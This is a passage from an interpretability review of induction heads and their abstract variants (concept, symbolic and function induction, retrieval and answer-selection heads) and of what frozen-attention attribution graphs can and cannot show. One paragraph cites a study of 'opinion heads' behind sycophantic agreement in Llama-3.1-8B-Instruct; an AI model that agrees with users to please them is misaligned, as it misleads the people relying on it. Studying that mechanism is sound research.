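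A head that matches loosely can also score low on the random tokens themselves. Suppose a head matches only by vowel, and five tokens in the first half of the sequence share each vowel. It would split its attention evenly among five positions, putting 0.2 on the correct one. Godey and Artzi count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, so they would exclude this one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3, so any heads like this one would be among the other 97 percent.

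A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that a head matches only identical tokens either. The translation and word-pattern heads from 2022 scored higher than the literal copying head. A token is most similar to itself, so when a random sequence repeats, a head that matches similar tokens may well attend to the same position as one that matches only identical tokens.

This matters most when researchers use the scores to rule out induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines "opinion heads", attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to a cue naming a target answer. To check that these were not just induction heads, the researchers looked for heads that scored in the top 5 percent on both prefix matching and copying. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, none of them among the ten strongest opinion heads. This is good evidence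 against literal induction but much weaker evidence against fuzzy induction, because a head that translates could also fail the copying test.

Estimates of how common induction is have the same limit. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that classic token-level induction makes up less than 2 percent of Mistral-7B's attention on prose, but that figure leaves out every match on sound, meaning or role. The paper also found that even exact matching is a matter of degree. A position after a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match, and a position after a three-token match drew still more.

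### Rules that cover a class of tokens

Feature pairs explain an attention score on one prompt, but a fuzzy match really calls for a general rule about what counts as similar. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to extract such rules from GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and described each output feature by the input features that activate it. For a query feature *q* and a key feature *k*, they compute the same product of directions as in QK attribution. They add a value score, which measures how strongly *k* promotes an output feature that reads along the direction *u*:

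$$\text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of *k*. If both numbers are high, the head follows a skip-gram rule: *k* earlier in the text and *q* now activate the output feature. One of their illustrations is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". Since "Canadian city" is a feature and not a token, the rule covers a whole class of similar words.

It can also have exceptions. "Montreal" is a Canadian city, but the model shouldn't predict "English" after it. Friedman and colleagues describe this with an absence rule, in which a feature attracts attention but doesn't promote the output. In GPT-2 Small, one output feature responds to "com" after an earlier "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses it. More than a quarter of the features had such a distractor even in the first layer. (A third type of rule depends on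 how often something occurs.)

Exceptions are easy to miss when someone describes a unit from the texts that activate it most, because those texts don't include the suppressed cases. The poetry head could also have exceptions, such as a word that has an "ee" sound but fails to match, and its top examples would not include them.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the output features fairly well, but less well in later layers, where fuzzy induction is more common. A more basic obstacle is that Friedman and colleagues find rules by looking for features that both attract attention and supply the content, while in induction these are different features. At the end of the "dream" line, for example, the sound attracts attention, but the head copies the line break. They acknowledge that the two sets of features need not coincide, and leave composition across layers, as in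 induction heads, to future work. For now, the method describes a generalized version of what a one-layer model can do.

### Induction without identical tokens

An artificial task shows that transformers can learn induction from similarity alone. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) replace tokens with random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, so that no two are ever the same. The last vector in the sequence, the query, resembles one earlier vector at a hidden position $t_0$, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that came next:

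$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The matrix *C* sets how strong the resemblance is, and *W* is the same in every sequence. Nothing else marks the hidden position, and there are no fixed pairs to memorize.

Two-layer transformers solved the task, but one-layer models never did. The two-layer models used the familiar circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. These heads appeared at the same time as a sharp drop in the loss.

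Gonon and colleagues measured the induction heads by their attention to the position after the hidden match and by the standard test on a repeated sequence. Both scores rose to nearly 1 together, although the models had trained only on similar matches. This is unsurprising, because a head that has learned to find similar vectors will find an exact repeat even more easily. In one typical setting, the dot product between the query and the hidden match averages about 0.69, compared with 1 for two identical vectors, while for unrelated vectors it is usually within about 0.25 of zero.

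This supports the first of the two explanations that Olsson and colleagues considered, in which literal copying is a special case of a more general match. It shows that a head can learn literal copying this way, but not that heads in language models did. The training data for those models contains a lot of exact repetition, and the early-layer heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku may have learned directly from that.

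The learned circuit also worked on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze all of the model except its input and output layers, which they retrained on the image-and-label task used by Singh and colleagues. The model reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the compute that training from scratch required. However, that task repeats an image exactly, so the circuit went from matching similar vectors to matching identical ones, which is easier than the reverse.

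The task also uses the same kind of resemblance in every sequence, whereas a language model has to determine which kind matters in each text. The vowel in "gleam" helps predict the end of a line of verse, but in a recipe, matching "cream" with "steam" by that vowel would not help. The query feature in the poetry head combines the sound with being at the end of a line, which may be how the model limits the match to places where it is useful.

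## Carrying forward meanings, roles and rules

Some attention heads perform abstract induction. They work like induction heads but carry forward something other than a token, such as a word's meaning, its role in a pattern or a rule for changing a number. A graph with frozen attention can show this abstract information if it travels through a head's values, but not if it only helps determine where the head attends.

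Researchers have mostly studied these heads without attribution graphs, so one usually has to use the circuits they found to infer what a frozen-attention graph would contain.

### Copying the meaning of a word

A tokenizer can split "waxwing", a kind of bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing", which an ordinary induction head would copy one at a time. Feucht and colleagues also found "concept induction heads", which copy whole words. Without their token-level induction heads, the models they studied paraphrased text.

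To find these heads, the researchers gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a string of random tokens that ended in a word like "waxwing", then the same string again. They recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a run where the first half was unrelated. A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely. Some heads also made "ax", the token after that, more likely. When random tokens replaced the real words, the largest such effect was at most a third as large, so the heads seem to copy meaningful units.

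Token induction heads and concept induction heads attend to different places. Just before the second "waxwing", a token induction head would attend to the earlier "w", while a concept induction head would attend to the earlier "wing", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues then removed heads while the models worked through a list of ten words and a matching second list. Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms when it lost its top concept induction heads, but it could still copy nonsense. When the top token induction heads were removed instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words with either set removed. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the token-head results were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

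Another test moved meanings between prompts. While the model was translating a word from Japanese to Chinese, the researchers inserted the outputs that concept induction heads had produced on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they inserted the outputs of 80 heads. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads, which represent the task a prompt calls for, instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

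Heads therefore output both the meaning and the target language, and a frozen graph could show both. It would not show how a concept induction head finds the right word in the first list. Feucht and colleagues did not analyze that step either, because they measured where heads attend and what they write without tracing the queries and keys.

The same division appears in a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku published in March 2025. For the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it did not show why the meaning changed. Kamath and colleagues later used QK attribution and found "opposite" features in the queries of the heads that carried these edges. When they suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

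### Roles in a pattern

Suppose a prompt contains "dog sun dog", then "cup map cup", then "pen sky". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "pen". Ordinary induction can't predict this, because neither "pen" nor "sky" appeared before this last group.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, which solved it 95 percent of the time with two examples made of random tokens. Half of the problems they analyzed used the pattern ABB instead. They describe a circuit with three kinds of head:

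| Head | Attends from | Attends to | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | The third word of an example | The same word earlier in that example | That word's place in the pattern |
| Symbolic induction head | The end of the prompt | The third words of the earlier examples | The role that comes next, A or B |
| Retrieval head | The end of the prompt | The word with that role in the unfinished example | The word itself |

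To separate roles from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different patterns. Both "dog sun dog, pen sky" and "sun dog dog, sky pen" should continue with "pen", but "pen" has role A in the first and role B in the second. The researchers inserted a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should stay "pen" if the head carries the word, but change to "sky" if it carries the role. Outputs from some early and middle heads pushed the model toward "sky", as the account predicts for the first two kinds of head.

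Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. As a control, removing low-scoring heads from the same layers reduced it to zero only after almost all the heads in the model were gone. The scores came from only 20 prompts, though, and the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on the task also developed symbol abstraction heads, with some of the same signatures.

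If this account is right, a frozen graph would leave out nearly all of the interesting computation. The symbolic induction heads carry the role to the end of the prompt through their values, so that step could appear in the full graph. But the role then affects the answer through the retrieval heads' queries, which determine whether those heads attend to "pen" or "sky". With attention frozen, the role has no path through those heads to the output, so pruning would probably remove it, leaving a graph that shows "pen" copied from "pen".

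Changing the examples to "dog sun sun" and "cup map map" would expose the mistake, because the full circuit would then answer "sky" while the frozen retrieval heads would still copy "pen". Here the frozen graph omits a whole chain of reasoning that ends in a choice of position, whereas in literal induction it omits one comparison between two tokens.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82). Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

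### A rule for changing numbers

A model that sees "1+1=3", "2+2=5" and "3+3=" can answer 6, by ordinary addition, or 7, by following the examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) found that six models from different developers could learn to add the extra 1, and did so more often when they saw more examples. In the main tests, the correct answer never matched an earlier one, so the models couldn't copy it.

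Ye and colleagues traced the behavior in Gemma-2 9B by running it on ordinary and off-by-one examples and swapping parts of the calculation between the runs. Their account has three steps:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model expects "2". A previous-token head carries information from that position to the next one, where the actual answer is "3".
2. At the last "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and carry forward the difference between what the model expected and what it saw.
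3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce the answer.

With 16 examples, the model was right 86 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those they would have had after ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0 percent and the model returned to ordinary addition on every problem. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

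The researchers also added the heads' outputs to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer "3". Each head contributed a different part of the rule. For an input *x*, one promoted *x* + 1, another suppressed *x* − 1, another promoted all digits above *x*, and another suppressed *x* itself. Together, the outputs of nine heads implemented the add-one rule. An explanation that named only the strongest head would therefore be incomplete.

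The circuit looks like ordinary induction, with previous-token heads followed by function induction heads that attend to earlier answers. But Ye and colleagues found the connection between the two by tracing what affected the function induction heads' values, not their keys. This connection is V-composition, which remains when attention is frozen.

A frozen graph could therefore show much of how the rule reaches the answer. The function induction heads have to attend to the earlier answers, and the graph wouldn't explain why they do, but those positions are probably much the same for ordinary and off-by-one addition. What differs is the content at those positions. The abstract part of this task is easier for the graph to represent than the repeated "Aunt" in the "Sally" prompt. (Ye and colleagues did not analyze the heads' query–key circuits or the role of MLPs, and their circuit doesn't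 fully account for the model's behavior.)

The same six heads also helped with other shifts, such as moving every multiple-choice answer one letter along or encoding letters with a Caesar cipher. They were less successful in base-8 addition, where the ordinary base-10 answer needs correcting only when a digit carries over. For example, 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8, so both digits of 48 have to change. The model changed both digits in only 16 of 100 such problems. In another 100 where only the last digit had to change, it did so in 14. It also changed 7 of 100 answers that were already correct. The model had picked up something like "add 2 to the digit" without reliably learning when to apply it.

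### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that learning from a few examples in a prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads.

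To identify these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving the capitals of countries. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely.

In seven models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both induction and function vectors, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in most models, the top heads of one kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other, so removing "induction heads" could also remove heads that carried function vectors.

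Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much prediction improves as a text goes on, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. A long text offers more chances to repeat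 names and phrases than a prompt that asks for the capital of a new country.

The ablations are strong evidence that heads that do only literal induction aren't necessary for most few-shot learning in the larger models. They are weaker evidence about heads with both properties, because keeping such a head doesn't show which property the model was using. Other induction heads might also have compensated for the ablated ones.

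The results also do not rule out more abstract kinds of induction. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, and the heads that carry roles in ABA patterns score poorly on that test. Yang and colleagues found that those heads are function-vector heads. If so, some function vectors may come from matching and copying roles. Function induction is harder to connect to function vectors, because in Llama 2 7B the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, while the known function-vector heads were all before layer 20.

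How the heads develop during training also suggests a connection. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that literal induction may be a step toward the more complex mechanism, though some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

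A frozen graph can include the whole path from the examples to the answer if an MLP feature uses the function vector, for instance to produce a Chinese word. When a retrieval head reads the vector only through its query, as in the ABA task, the graph cannot show how the vector affects the answer.

### Answers that differ from the attended text

A model can also answer from a passage without copying any of the words its heads attend to. In an example from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" but promotes the name "Yuki". Earlier methods for finding retrieval heads would miss this head because they looked for heads that attend to the same token the model produces.

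Gema and colleagues instead measure what a head writes. If *u* is the direction that raises the correct answer's logit, position *k* contributes

$$\phi_k = A_{qk}\; u^\top W_O W_V\, x_k$$

A head's score is the sum of the contributions from the passage that contains the answer, minus the average contribution from the same amount of text elsewhere. A head that attends strongly to the passage but writes nothing relevant scores about zero.

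The method was tested on long prompts in which the question and the relevant sentence may share no words. Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced this to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. With the method's 50 heads disabled, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, so those heads aren't needed for every kind of answer.

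As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that promoted the answer strongly from text outside the passage, and performance stayed near normal. This helps address the possible concern that selecting heads because they promote the correct answer and then removing them is circular. Disabling the 50 selected heads also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less severely, so these heads are not specialized in non-literal retrieval.

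Ranking heads by attention weights alone sometimes worked better than ranking them by what they wrote. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads ranked by attention reduced the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads selected by what they wrote. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads ranked by attention left the score at 0.148.

The formula for $\phi_k$ treats $A_{qk}$ as given, so it is the same calculation as a frozen edge through one head to the answer's logit. A frozen graph can therefore represent "Yuki" coming from "Eiffel Tower". But Gema and colleagues disabled the heads by replacing their queries with an average query, which changes only where the heads attend and would have no effect if attention were frozen. They had found these heads with a frozen-attention measure, but the heads mattered because their attention responded to the question, which such a measure can't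 explain.

### The multiple-choice question

The multiple-choice question about the Second World War offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The March 2025 graph traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer only to the "B" in the list. The graph would have looked much the same if the model always chose the middle option.

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the model copies "B" to the position of "1945" and marks that position with a "correct answer" feature. A head at the end of the prompt would then attend to the marked position and copy the letter stored there. They couldn't test this with their graph, because the mark would affect only the head's keys.

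When QK attribution later revealed such features on the key side of the heads that carried the letter, Kamath and colleagues tested their role by changing them only there. They suppressed the features for option B in one experiment, and in two others they also added them to option A or option C. They say the results validated the mechanism. These experiments are a much better test than suppressing "B" itself, which would also change the answer if the heads chose options by position.

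Error nodes still hide most of how the model decides that 1945 is correct, though the graph suggests that the model combines features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question. Other research also indicates that attention is central to the choice. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the prediction of a particular answer symbol to attention in a few middle layers. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, describe a model as first deciding on an answer and then binding it to a symbol.

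Models can't rely only on "correct answer" features to answer multiple-choice questions. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* considers prompts that list the options before the question. A left-to-right model has not yet seen the question when it processes an option such as "1945", so it can't mark that option as correct. The post reports that Llama 3 models seem to use similar mechanisms for both orders, but its evidence comes only from heads that affect the output directly, and those heads could receive different information in each case. The steering results for Claude 3.5 Haiku concern a prompt where the question comes first, so they could be right about that prompt even if the model needs another method when the options come first.

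In 2026, Luger and colleagues examined one of the heads from this circuit on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with classifying a text's sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its keys contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and its queries contained features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. Like an induction head, it copied what was stored at the position it attended to.

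In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature points in a direction nearly unrelated to those of other features that mark relevant content, but the head's key weights bring them close together. This suggests that the head treats them as instances of one thing. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they had examined only a few examples and had no description precise enough to test on new text.

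If they are right, the answer-selection head is an induction head in a broad sense. It attends to content with the mark that the current task calls for, rather than to a token whose preceding token matches the current one. The copy path hardly changes, so a frozen graph shows the letter "B" and the name "Sally" in the same way and leaves out what makes the two cases different.

### When plain induction is enough

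Behavior that looks abstract can also come from ordinary induction. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama-3.1-8B seemed to build a map from a list of words. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a random walk through it, such as "apple bird milk sand", where each word was next to the previous one on the grid. After about 1,000 words, the model assigned around 90 percent of its probability to valid next words. When the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed a grid.

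Park and colleagues argued that reorganizing the vectors allowed the model to perform the task. Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Consecutive words are always neighbors, so whatever followed "apple" earlier is a valid prediction the next time the word appears, and ordinary induction can make that prediction without a map.

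Arditi tested this by removing heads:

| Heads removed | Probability given to valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| 32 random heads | About 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% |

The plotted grid remained after the loss of 32 induction heads, although performance was poor. It disappeared after the loss of 32 previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that these heads create the grid as a side effect. At each position they add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbor. Averaged over many appearances of word *i*, with neighbors *N(i)*, this gives roughly

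$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

One round of this mixing was enough to turn random vectors into a clear grid. In the terms of the textbook circuit, the second part of the formula is an average of shifted tokens. But the toy model leaves out the heads' OV matrices, which would change the vectors the heads add. It also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though the previous-token heads are active from the start.

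A replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, posted on jackransome's personal blog, partly supports the original interpretation. jackransome removed the three dimensions that best captured the grid from the model's internal vectors. The probability of valid next words fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random dimensions made no difference. Removing the grid dimensions also lowered performance in models that had already lost their top previous-token heads. With 32 of those heads missing, performance fell from 28 to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance.

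These results show that the model uses something in those dimensions, but not that it uses a map. If the grid is made of shifted tokens, removing it also removes information that the induction heads' keys need, so plain induction would also get worse. The experiment is therefore evidence against the grid being a useless by-product, but it leaves Arditi's explanation of the predictions largely intact.

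A frozen graph would show earlier words being copied, but not whether a shifted token or a map directed the attention. A one-way walk would be a better test. In such a walk, "apple" might sometimes follow "bird", but "bird" would never follow "apple". A model with a map of the grid should still treat "bird" as a valid next word after "apple", while plain induction would provide no basis for that prediction.
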